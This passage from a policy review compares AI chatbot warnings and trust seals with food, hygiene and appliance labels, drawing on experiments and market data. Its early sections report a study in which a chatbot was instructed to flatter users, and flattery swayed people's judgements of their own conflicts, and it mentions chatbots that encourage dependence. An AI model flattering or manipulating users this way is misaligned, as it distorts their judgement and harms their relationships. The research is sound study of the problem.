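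The plain statement that the chatbot is AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. This is a problem for legislators, because recent proposals on social uses of AI have concentrated on that kind of notice. The two explicit warnings lowered trust only slightly. An effect size of −0.16 puts the average person who saw a warning at about the 44th percentile of trust in the group that saw no banner. Neither warning reliably changed how people judged their own conduct or what they intended to do about it.

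Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, and may give a false sense of protection. The evidence that influence is not reduced is stronger for people's willingness to repair the conflict than for their belief that they were right. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to accept "no meaningful effect" only if the interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. For willingness to repair the conflict, the longer warning clearly meets this criterion and the shorter one narrowly misses it. For people's belief that they were right, neither warning meets it, because the intervals reach 0.19 and 0.20. The estimates of −0.08 and −0.09 are also close to the −0.11 for trust in performance, which did count as an effect. So the warnings may have made people a little less sure that they were right, although even the most favourable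 values in the intervals would be small effects.

The experiment had no group with a chatbot that pushed back, so it can't show how much of the flattery's influence a warning removed. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict than non-flattering ones do.

Someone might trust a chatbot less and still be swayed by it because a warning affects their considered judgement of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The ratings fit this explanation, because neither warning reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Another possibility is that people accept a general warning but think it applies to others. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning may make users feel they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more. The experiment wasn't designed to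 tell these explanations apart.

The drop in people's intention to use the chatbot again may be the most useful result for labels. A banner that fails to protect someone during a conversation could still help them decide to switch to another chatbot, and a less flattering one would remove the problem. This is a reason to show the information where people choose a chatbot, as well as in the chat window.

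### Seals that are meant to raise trust

Other experiments test labels with the opposite purpose, to reassure people that somebody has checked an AI system. Their results conflict. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favourable ones, from a survey of 302 Swiss adults representative of the population in age and gender. Each participant picked one imaginary high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, and rated both from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss seal based on 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated both systems again as if each had earned the label.

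With the seal, trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. People still trusted high-stakes systems with the seal less than low-stakes systems without it. Eighty-one percent said they would prefer an AI with a label to one without.

Again, people can like a seal without knowing what it means. In interviews with 12 other people, 11 thought the security criteria covered what they had expected, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". Some wanted to know how often the AI was right, which the seal doesn't cover, and warned that without this information the seal could encourage "blind trust".

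Three other studies found much less of an effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online study, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested only the wording of the label. They gave each of 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, followed by three stories about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. The word made no difference to how much people blamed the AI, how confident they would feel using it, or whether they intended to use it. "Trustworthy" scored higher on two of 13 outcomes, ease of use and the impression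 that the AI was benevolent. With a 5% threshold and 13 independent outcomes, chance alone would produce two or more such results about one time in seven. The study also had no group without a label, so it can't show whether either word is better than no label.

In the fourth study, *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to hand to a financial adviser. They also measured participants' opinions. For one group, the adviser was a program called FinBot, with no information about its quality. For a second group, FinBot had a certificate from TÜV, an agency that Germans know from car inspections. For a third, it had a mathematical proof that it respected clients' attitude to risk. A fourth group had a human adviser.

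On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 for the plain FinBot, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the proven one. Average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, and the differences were not significant. People who saw the proof felt they understood the program better than people who saw nothing, but they didn't trust it more.

The null result on trust is much more precise than the one on money. Even a modest gain in trust is unlikely, since the data are consistent with an increase of at most about 0.12 standard deviations. The amount of money, however, could plausibly be anywhere from €3,000 lower to €12,000 higher with the proven FinBot than with the plain one, and a difference near the upper end would matter to a bank. A study several times as large could find that a proof changes what people do with their money but not their stated trust.

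Later in the same experiment, participants learned that the adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. This changed their trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. A seal may therefore matter most before people have any experience of a product. It may also backfire. The website OwnYourAI summarises another experiment in which a certified system that performed unreliably fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one, and lost more trust as a result.

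### Why the results on AI seals differ

One proposed explanation, from research on website seals, is the "trust tipping point". Under this explanation, a seal raises trust only when trust starts below a certain point, because above it visitors already trust the site enough. Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in a randomised online experiment with 240 people. Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, found it again with 191 people online and added a field experiment with 306. Certificates did not make visitors more likely to register on a site that was already above the tipping point.

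Wischnewski and colleagues use the tipping point hypothesis to explain why their AI seals had no effect, but researchers don't quite agree on what it predicts. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, take it to mean that seals work best on moderately trusted systems and do little for those at either extreme. On Adam's version, the least trusted systems can still benefit, so the two interpretations differ on whether a seal would be useful on a chatbot that people deeply distrust.

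Scharowski's results give the hypothesis some support, because the seal helped more where trust started lower. But a strict threshold is hard to reconcile with the numbers. FinBot's starting score of 3.16 out of 5 equals 54 on a 0 to 100 scale, and its seals didn't raise trust. If the threshold is below 54, the Swiss seal should have raised trust in low-stakes AI very little, since it started at 67, but trust rose by 6.6 points. About a quarter of the Swiss participants had rated the low-stakes AI at 50 or lower. If all the gain came from them, their ratings would have had to rise by about 26 points on average, nearly three times the average gain for high-stakes AI. The two studies used different scales and questions, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis, but the tipping point probably isn't the main reason their results conflict.

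The studies' designs offer a more plausible explanation. Tausch and colleagues compared separate groups, none of which knew what the others saw. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, Swiss participants rated the same AI twice. Between ratings, they answered questions about how important the label's criteria were and whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Seventy-one per cent said it would, and they may have raised their second rating to be consistent with that answer. No group rated the AI twice without a label, so the study can't separate the label's effect from the effect of being asked about it.

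They report effect sizes of 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium, but their method also makes the gains look larger. They divide the average gain by the spread of individual gains. Dividing by the spread of people's ratings, as studies with separate groups do, gives about 0.18 to 0.30.

The wording may also have weakened the certificate's effect on trust. The certificate covered processes and not results, so the text about the certified FinBot accurately added that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". A real seal would seldom carry such a plain disclaimer, so real seals might raise trust more than the FinBot study suggests, whether or not that trust is warranted.

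These studies suggest that a seal from a body people already trust can raise trust in an AI system, probably by a small amount. It is less clear that this would be a good thing. None of the studies varied how safe the AI was, so they can't show whether a seal helps people tell good systems from bad ones. They also didn't ask anyone to choose between two chatbots with different grades, as the parent looking for a homework helper has to do. Fischer and colleagues came closer to this when they interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and had them compare labels for two image-recognition models. One said the label let them decide immediately, but the choice had no real consequences for the participants.

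### Time, stakes and producers

Most people will see an AI label many times, but experiments provide little evidence about the effect of repeated exposure. In the calorie studies, people saw labels for anywhere from less than a day to 13 weeks. Ibrahim's participants had one conversation. A regular user might see the same banner several hundred times in a year and stop noticing it after the first week, or might gradually come to doubt the chatbot's praise. Evans, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2025) modelled 20 years of food labels in England in *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*. They had to assume that the effect on shoppers stays constant, because there was no evidence either way.

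The stakes in experiments are usually low or imaginary, but this doesn't always inflate the results. Calorie labels had about the same effect whether or not people were spending their own money. For warning labels, the mostly laboratory-based studies found a 12.9% cut in energy purchases. That is larger than the 8.3% cut that Evans and colleagues cite for Chile after it made warnings compulsory, even though Chile restricted food marketing to children at the same time. The AI studies have no such real-world comparison. Ibrahim's participants discussed real conflicts, but they reported only their intentions, minutes after the conversation ended, and some who said they should apologise may never have done so.

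Finally, an experiment normally holds the product fixed so that any difference between the groups must come from the label. This is good method, but it excludes one of the main ways a label could work, which is by leading companies to change the product. If manufacturers respond to a label by removing most of the trans fat from their products, shoppers benefit even if they never read it. The chatbot in Ibrahim's experiment was instructed to flatter users whatever the banner said. A company required to display such a banner could change those instructions, but we can only learn whether companies do so by studying a real market.

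## Market data on compulsory labels

When a government makes a label compulsory, researchers get something close to an experiment. Every firm has to comply by the same date, including those whose sales will fall, so researchers can compare what people bought and what firms made before and after. Many use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in labelled products with the change in unlabelled ones. This removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession.

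Products don't receive labels at random, and the unlabelled ones aren't a clean control group, because shoppers who put back a labelled cereal often buy an unlabelled one instead. If labelled sales fall by 5% and unlabelled sales rise by 5%, comparing the two gives a drop of about 10%, twice the true fall. The advantage of market data over laboratory experiments is that shoppers spend their own money over months or years, and firms can change their products.

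### Chile's warning labels

Chile's Food Act took effect in June 2016. It required a warning such as "High in sugar" or "High in calories" on packaged food with more than 22.5 g of sugar or 350 kcal per 100 g, and it also set limits for sodium and saturated fat. The Act banned schools from selling labelled products and firms from advertising them to children under 14.

Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, tracked breakfast cereal purchases through this change using Walmart checkout records from May 2015 to March 2018. Walmart accounts for more than 40% of Chilean supermarket sales, and the records covered 94 cereals and about 524,000 regular customers. The researchers also measured what shoppers believed about each cereal in the absence of labels. Because Chile already had labels, they surveyed 1,500 people in August 2019 in Argentina, which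 has a similar food market and had no such labels yet. Respondents had a fairly good idea of which cereals were sugary (the correlation between belief and fact was 0.76) but a poor idea of which were high in calories (0.26).

Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to unlabelled ones, and the gap lasted until the end of the data. The label had a lasting effect mainly on cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in calories. Sales of these fell by around 40% and did not recover. Sales of cereals that people already believed to be high in calories fell somewhat at first, but the effect faded after six months. The advertising ban applied to both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference.

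Manufacturers also changed their recipes. Of 27 cereals above the sugar limit in 2016, nine were below it by 2018, and six of those nine contained between 20 and 22.5 g. Of 55 cereals above the calorie limit, 13 fell below it, and eight of those clustered at 350 kcal. Weighted by earlier sales, the market's average sugar concentration fell by 11.5% and its average calorie concentration by 2.8%.

The nutrition tables show that sugar fell by an average of 8.2 g per 100 g among the cereals that bunched just below the sugar threshold. The replacements are less clearly an improvement. Barahona and colleagues found ingredient lists for 17 of the 20 reformulated cereals. About half of the 17 now contained maltitol, a sweetener, and some contained stevia or sucralose. People who worry about sweeteners will think that firms partly replaced one problem with another that Chile's labels don't cover.

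### Why firms' responses favour a stricter limit

Barahona and colleagues fitted a model of the cereal market to the data and ran it with and without firms' responses to find out how much of the benefit came from firms. Their measure of consumer gain combines better health, money saved and any change in how much people enjoy what they eat.

| What firms can change in the model | Consumer gain per person per year |
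| --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0.27 |
| Prices | $0.25 |
| Prices and recipes | $0.46 |

Price changes alone slightly reduce the gain, because unlabelled cereals become more expensive. When firms can also change recipes, the gain is 70% larger than if they do nothing, even though the new recipes cost more to make. The dollar amounts are small because the average customer spent about $25 a year on cereal. The 70% figure assumes that the new recipes taste the same as the old ones, so reformulation adds less to the gain if shoppers dislike the maltitol.

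This affects where a government should set the limit. If recipes couldn't change, a label would only sort cereals into two groups, and the best limit would be the one that made those groups most useful to shoppers. In a simplified version of the model, where people misjudge only sugar, that limit is 16.5 g.

But firms do respond, and a limit affects only the products above it. Under a limit of 16.5 g, the maker of a cereal with 15 g has no reason to change it, and the maker of one with 20 g will cut only to 16.5 g. Under a limit of 8.5 g, the first firm must remove 6.5 g to avoid a warning, which is less than the average cut that bunching firms actually made. The second must remove 11.5 g and may decide not to, since in the model the cost rises with the square of the cut. The best limit in the model is 8.5 g because, although it is less informative than 16.5 g, it gives more firms a reason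 to reduce sugar. Consumers gain 20% more than they would at 16.5 g, and sugar intake falls by an additional 38%.

A warning label gives a firm no reason to cut sugar from a product, such as a very sweet cereal, that it can't get below the label's threshold. A tax on each gram of sugar does give it a reason, and in the model the best sugar tax reduces sugar intake by 31% more than labels do. But consumers gain less overall from the tax because they pay more.

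### Other foods and other countries

Labels might work better on cereal than on other foods. *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to all the food Walmart sold in Chile. After the law, customers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar spent. The drop began when the labels appeared and lasted for the rest of the period studied. Both shoppers' choices and firms' recipe changes contributed to it. Because the law applied to the whole country at once, these figures compare purchases before and after it, without a control group.

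Shoppers switched between cereals but not from cereal to eggs. Cereal's share of breakfast spending was 9.9% both before and after the law. Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones. The relative fall was about 10% for soft drinks, and sales of sweets at the checkout did not noticeably change. People already knew which soft drinks were sugary (the correlation was 0.94), so the label gave them little new information. Another possible reason for the smaller fall in soft drinks, according to Barahona and colleagues, is that they are either regular or diet, with little in between, and people who like one may not accept the other.

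Because all solid foods had the same limit, the warnings also couldn't help shoppers choose within categories that made up 59% of spending, where either nearly every product had a warning or almost none did.

Recipes changed most where sugar was easy to replace. Nearly all yogurts above the sugar limit fell below it, compared with 5% of cookies. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a sweetener, but sugar gives cookies their bulk, and they may crumble without it. The yogurt figure depends on treating yogurt as a liquid, for which Chile set lower limits. Reyes, Taillie and colleagues (2020) treated it as a solid in *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* and found no yogurt above any limit even before the law.

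Reyes and colleagues give the best overview of the Chilean food supply. In the law's first year, the share of packaged products above at least one limit fell from 51% to 44%, and most of the changes were close to the limits. The share of milk drinks above the sugar limit fell from 32% to 2%. The share of cheeses above the saturated fat limit was 80% before the law and 85% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

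Mexico brought in similar warnings, with stricter limits, in October 2020. *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods* (Salgado, Pedraza and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,000 top-selling products before the policy, after its announcement, and again a few months after the labels became compulsory. The share of bread and other cereals above the sodium limit fell from 93% to about 30%, though this group had only about 44 products. Sweets hardly changed. For several foods, products bunched just below a limit, as in Chile.

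Some products that lost one warning still carried others. Among cereal-based desserts, the share above the sodium limit fell from 48% to 19%, but 97% still had at least one warning. The study has no control group, so other trends may have contributed. But most of the change came after the summer of 2020, and a slow trend would probably have caused more of it in the three years before.

Mexico also requires products with sweeteners to carry a notice that they are not recommended for children. The share of solid dairy products with sweeteners fell by 29 percentage points, whereas many of Chile's cereal makers had added them. Mexico's soft drink makers did not cut back on sweeteners, but the contrast with Chile still suggests that firms pay close attention to which ingredients a label covers.

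Evidence from elsewhere is broadly similar. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan (2023) reviewed 39 studies in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* and concluded that compulsory labels changed recipes more, and more consistently, than voluntary ones. The countries with compulsory schemes also used different label designs, which may explain some of the difference.

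### How far to trust a famous result

For years, the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows were the best-known success of compulsory disclosure. In November 1997, a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a card after each inspection, with an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. By the end of 1998, most cities in the county required restaurants to display the card.

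Jin and Leslie (2003) reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that compulsory restaurant grades raised inspection scores by 5.3%, raised revenue at restaurants with an A by 5.7%, and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%. The fall in admissions was crucial because scores can rise when inspectors become more lenient, even if kitchens get no cleaner.

The average score rose from about 75 in 1996 to 90 in late 1998, but the county also changed its scoring rules twice. Jin and Leslie estimate that those changes added 8.1 and 2.3 points, and that the compulsory cards added 4.4. About two-thirds of the rise therefore came from the rule changes rather than from cleaner kitchens or the grades.

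Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the hospital result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). By then nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted grades, and officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates the three identified. The researchers extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more common than hospital admissions.

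The longer record shows a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single ranch. The outbreak was fading just as Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grades, and cases fell just as much in neighbouring Orange County, which has not used such grades in modern times.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
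| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which the outbreak did not reach. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other Southern California counties, treating them as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had, but the method still estimated a fall in hospital admissions of about 24%, compared with 27% for Los Angeles in their version of the data.

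Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison and assumed that these followed the same trend as foodborne illness outside Los Angeles, but one was rising while the other fell. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero.

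In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades may have improved hygiene across the region. The outbreak is a better explanation, though theirs is possible. Cases in both counties were falling before 1998, and Ho and colleagues tested for spillovers and found none that were significant.

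The original result is no longer good evidence that the grades prevent illness, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that they had no effect. The margin of error includes a fall of up to about 18%, not far from the original claim. Ho and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper that the better research designs can't reliably detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions.

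Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and later evidence suggests that diners do consider hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second alert.

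Ho (2012), in *Fudging the nudge*, documented restaurant grade inflation in San Diego and found that inspectors in New York differed so much from one another that the grades were unreliable. Cutoffs also allow a small act of leniency to change a grade. In Los Angeles, inspectors deducted 2 points for a working but dirty toilet, so overlooking one could turn an 89 into a 91 and a B into an A. If inspectors often did this, scores would cluster just above 90. But restaurants that cleaned just enough to earn an A would produce the same cluster. Telling the two apart requires a measure of hygiene that doesn't come from the inspectors, which hospital admissions were supposed to provide.

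### Why trans fat moved most

Producers in the pooled food studies cut artificial trans fat far more than sodium, partly because trans fat was unusually easy to remove. It came mostly from partly hydrogenated oil, which manufacturers could often replace with another oil without customers noticing. Denmark had shown that the food industry could manage without it. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan note that the country restricted artificial trans fat in 2004, and that one estimate is that this prevented about 26 deaths from heart disease per 100,000 people a year.

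The label also gave manufacturers a clear target. In the United States, trans fat has had its own line in the nutrition table since 2006, and a product with less than half a gram per serving can declare 0 g. A firm that changed its oil could therefore print a zero, which is easy to understand. By contrast, the two studies of purely numerical front-of-pack labels in Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan's review found no effect on recipes.

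The pooled figure probably overstates the effect of labels, because manufacturers also faced bad publicity and the prospect of bans. The case shows how far producers will go when a change is cheap and several pressures favour it.

### When a compulsory label works

Compulsory labels changed these markets most when the attribute was measurable, buyers didn't already know what the label disclosed, and a good substitute existed. Sugar in cereal is easy to measure, since any competent laboratory can check it. Restaurant hygiene is harder, because the score depends on the inspector. Much of what people want to know about a chatbot is hard to measure for a similar reason, and even ImpactBench's experts often disagreed about whether a model had behaved well.

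A label must also correct a mistaken belief. Most people have heard that chatbots get facts wrong, so a general warning about errors may do as little as a sugar warning on a cola. A label showing that one popular chatbot encourages dependence much more than another would be more useful, because users can't easily see this for themselves.

Finally, buyers need a better product to switch to, and firms need an affordable way to make one. The models in ImpactBench did so badly at supporting learning that a strict limit might put a warning on every chatbot. The warning would then not help parents choose between chatbots, just as Chile's labels give shoppers little help in choosing between chocolate bars. It could still do some good if developers can fix the problem as cheaply as yogurt makers replaced sugar. If the fix makes chatbots less pleasant to use, developers may accept the label, as cookie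 makers did.

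## Market data on voluntary labels

When labels are voluntary, a labelled cereal may be healthier than an unlabelled one because its maker improved the recipe to earn a better rating, or because only the makers of already healthy cereals chose to use the label. Researchers can separate these explanations by tracking the same products before and after they adopt the label. They have done this for the Health Star Rating on food in Australia and New Zealand, and have also studied in detail how firms and buyers respond to Energy Star on American refrigerators.

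In both cases, the law already makes firms publish the facts behind the voluntary label. Packaged food has to carry a nutrition table, and American refrigerators have to carry the EnergyGuide label. This makes joining the voluntary scheme cheap and lets researchers work out how a product that stayed out would have scored. Chatbots have no equivalent of the nutrition table, so a developer would have to pay for the tests behind a label, and outsiders can only know how an unlabelled chatbot would score if somebody else has tested it.

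### Who displays Health Stars

The Health Star Rating, which the Australian and New Zealand governments launched in 2014, is a graded label that runs from half a star to five stars in half-star steps. Manufacturers calculate their own ratings using a formula that counts energy, saturated fat, sugar and sodium against a product, and fibre, protein, fruit, vegetables, nuts and legumes in its favour.

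In *Selective industry adoption of a voluntary front-of-pack nutrition label*, Keaney, Maganja and colleagues (2024) checked 21,917 products in Australian supermarkets in 2023 and found star ratings on 37% of them. Manufacturers displayed the rating on 61% of products that scored five stars but on only 16% of those that scored half a star, the lowest score. Labelled products averaged 3.4 stars and unlabelled ones 2.4. If buyers assumed that unlabelled products had the lowest score, manufacturers would label every product that scored above half a star.

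Firms hide bad ratings, but they also leave off many good ones. Uptake was 53% among products with at least 3.5 stars and 24% among the rest, which implies that about a third of all unlabelled products would have scored 3.5 or more. A missing rating is therefore only weak evidence that a product is unhealthy. A shopper who assumed that an unlabelled product was average would be wrong by less than half a star, on average. This helps the worst products, because shoppers have little reason to be suspicious of a missing rating when so many good products lack one too.

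In Australia, higher-rated products are more likely to carry the label, but nearly four in ten of the best products still have no stars. Simple models of disclosure don't explain this well, because they predict that every product above a certain rating will be labelled and none below it. Some firms may decide for a whole brand at once, or may not think a rating increases food sales.

Low uptake is common in schemes like this one. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan found that voluntary labels that interpret nutrition for the shopper reached less than 35% of products, whatever their design. Canada's Health Check logo was on less than 5% of products ten years after its launch, and closed in 2014. Compulsion makes a large difference. Jones, Maganja and colleagues (2024), in *Voluntary versus mandatory food labels, Australia*, compared Health Stars with a label showing the country of origin, which is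 compulsory for most foods. By 2023 the origin label was on 93% of the products that had to carry it and 48% of those for which it was optional. Health Stars had peaked at 42% in 2021 and slipped to 39%. (This is a little higher than Keaney's figure because the two studies counted slightly differently.)

### What joining does to the recipe

The best evidence on how voluntary labels affect recipes comes from Bablani, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues (2020), *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation*. They tracked 58,905 products in supermarkets in Auckland from 2013 to 2019 and in Sydney from 2014 to 2018. By the end, more than 35% of products scoring four stars or more displayed their stars, compared with less than 15% of those scoring two or fewer.

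Their difference-in-differences model can be written as

y = γ + μ + β × label + error,

where y is, for example, the sodium in a given product in a given year. The term γ is a constant for each product, so a salty soup is compared only with itself. The term μ is a constant for each year, which absorbs any trend common to all food. That leaves β as the extra change in products that adopted the label. It rests on 1,785 products in New Zealand and 2,462 in Australia, since the great majority never joined.

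| Change in labelled products relative to unlabelled ones | New Zealand | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sodium | −4.0% (−6.4% to −1.7%) | −1.4% (−2.7% to 0.0%) |
| Sugar | −2.3% (−3.7% to −0.9%) | −1.1% (−2.3% to +0.1%) |
| Energy | −0.1% (−0.5% to +0.4%) | −0.5% (−0.8% to −0.1%) |
| Saturated fat | −1.2% (−2.9% to +0.4%) | +0.8% (−0.4% to +2.0%) |
| Star rating | +0.07 stars | +0.03 stars |

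These effects are small. A gain of 0.07 stars is equivalent to one labelled product in 14 rising by a full star while the others stay the same. More than 70% of labelled products had the same rating at the end as at the start.

The estimated effect of a label depends heavily on whether the study has a control group. An earlier New Zealand study compared labelled products before and after they joined the scheme and found that sodium fell by 49 mg per 100 g. Bablani and colleagues put the fall at 16 mg, partly because they subtracted the change in unlabelled food over the same period. Evaluations of an AI label that only check whether labelled models got safer could likewise overstate its effect, because unlabelled models may be getting safer too.

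Even the smaller estimate may overstate the label's effect. Manufacturers decide on the recipe and the label together, so a firm that already planned to cut the salt in its soup might add the stars to advertise the cut. Bablani and colleagues found no sign that labelled products were already improving faster before they joined, and their results held up when they matched labelled products with similar unlabelled ones. This makes a long-running difference between the groups unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that some firms changed the recipe and the packaging in the same year for some other reason.

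A formula that scores good and bad ingredients together also lets a firm earn stars without removing anything harmful, for example by adding protein to a sugary bar. There is little sign that firms did this on a large scale. Protein content didn't change, and fibre rose slightly in New Zealand but fell slightly in Australia. The study's data couldn't show whether manufacturers had replaced sugar with sweeteners, as many Chilean cereal makers did.

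### The worst products gain most and join least

The averages hide a large difference between good and bad products. The table shows the change when products joined, in grams or milligrams per 100 g (or 100 ml).

| Rating before joining | Sodium, New Zealand | Sodium, Australia | Sugar, New Zealand | Sugar, Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1.5 stars | −59.4 mg | −12.2 mg | −0.46 g | −0.72 g |
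| 4 to 5 stars | −3.7 mg | +1.6 mg | −0.07 g | +0.08 g |

The pattern for sodium in New Zealand could be due to chance, but for sugar and the overall rating it is clear in both countries. This is to be expected, because a five-star product can't rise further, while the maker of a half-star product that joins has to print that half star on the front of the pack unless it improves the recipe.

In Australia, a product that began with half a star gained about 0.15 stars by joining. If 16% of such products join, as in 2023, the average gain across all of them is 0.024 stars. Making the label compulsory would raise this about sixfold if the remaining firms responded like those that joined. They might respond less, because the volunteers were presumably the firms that found improvement easiest, or more, because the firms that stayed out have the most embarrassing ratings to hide. Bablani and colleagues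 conclude that governments should make such labels compulsory. That seems right if the aim is to improve the worst products, although the study's data come entirely from volunteers.

Similarly, a developer whose chatbot already handles conversations about self-harm well has good reason to publish a grade, but publishing it will change little about the chatbot. A grade would do more good on a chatbot that handles these conversations badly, but under a voluntary scheme its developer is the least likely to publish one.

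### Whether shoppers bought healthier food

The evidence that Health Stars changed what people bought is weak. Seenivasan, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Trends (2014–2018) in the healthiness of packaged food purchases of Australian consumers*, analysed the grocery purchases of 6,284 households. The average rating of a household's packaged food, including estimated ratings for unlabelled products, fell from 2014 to 2017 and rose in 2018, when about 35% of products had stars. At the end of 2018 it was still 0.4% lower than at the end of 2014. Households that bought more labelled products had healthier baskets, and purchases were healthier in categories where more products had stars.

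Seenivasan and colleagues see this as consistent with labels leading people to buy healthier food, though they say they can't establish cause. The association would arise even if labels had no effect, because healthy products are more likely to display stars, so a family that starts eating better for any reason will buy more labelled products. The energy in the average basket also rose by 22% between early 2014 and late 2016, then fell by 14% over the next two years. Labels on a third of products can't explain such large swings, so something else was changing in the data.

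Other studies found no effect on what people bought. Seenivasan and colleagues report that *Effect of voluntary Health Star Rating labels on healthier food purchasing* found none in household purchases in New Zealand from 2013 to 2019. Bablani and colleagues cite randomised trials, run through a phone app, in which Health Stars also failed to improve purchases. The small changes in recipes are thus better established than any change in shopping. This gives some support to the idea that a label can influence producers who merely expect buyers to care.

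### From a voluntary target to a proposed law

In 2019 the two governments set targets for the industry to display stars on half of all eligible products by November 2023 and on 70% by November 2025. If firms missed the last target, ministers would consider making the stars mandatory. According to the official count by Health Star Rating (2026), the scheme's own website, 10,764 of 27,939 eligible Australian products displayed stars in 2025, or 39%, up from 35% a year earlier. New Zealand reached 36%.

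The ministers responsible for food in both countries met on 13 February 2026. According to their communiqué (Food Ministers' Meeting, 2026), they were concerned that low uptake had limited the system's effectiveness and undermined consumer trust. Research also showed that people liked the stars but misunderstood them. Many didn't know that the ratings are only meant for comparing similar products, such as one yogurt with another. A majority of ministers voted to ask the regulator, Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), for a proposal to make the stars compulsory.

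Under FSANZ's *P1067 Health Star Rating system*, most packaged food would have to carry the star symbol, in a standard design and place, with a rating from a prescribed formula. Firms would have at least three years to comply, and shops would have another two to sell old stock. A second public consultation runs from 28 October to 23 December 2026. Ministers discussed the scheme again on 4 December, and Food Processing's *Food Ministers' Meeting in December* (2026) reports that they are planning an Australian information campaign for February to May 2027. They have not yet made a final decision, and the stars remain voluntary.

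If ministers approved the proposal in 2027, the last unlabelled products would leave the shelves in about 2032, 18 years after the launch. Australia's experience suggests that a government starting with a voluntary AI label, as Singapore has, should set its target and deadline at the start. An 18-year delay would also do more harm in AI, where developers replace their models every few months.

### Refrigerators at the pass mark

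To earn the Energy Star seal, a refrigerator must use a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum for its kind. That percentage rose from 10% to 15% in January 2004 and to 20% in April 2008. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) collected the reported efficiency of full-size models on the American market from 2003 onwards.

The refrigerator models fell into two clusters, one exactly at the legal minimum and one exactly at the seal's requirement. Few did better than the seal required. This is close to what the pass-mark model predicts. Each manufacturer tended to sell both kinds of refrigerator, so the clusters didn't come from a split between green firms and careless ones.

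When the requirement rose, the upper cluster of models moved up with it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the programme, usually announced a new requirement a year ahead. Manufacturers introduced models that met it in the meantime, and dropped old models once they had lost the seal. The share of models at the legal minimum also tended to shrink over time. A seal can therefore keep improving products, but only if somebody keeps raising the requirement. Houde mentions that firms might resist this by holding back an innovation so that the regulator doesn't learn how much more it could require.

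Manufacturers reported the efficiency figures themselves, so the clusters alone can't show how much of the improvement was real. For most of the programme's history, a firm could certify its products just by sending the EPA a list. The agency introduced independent testing after government investigators found in 2010 that the programme was too lenient.

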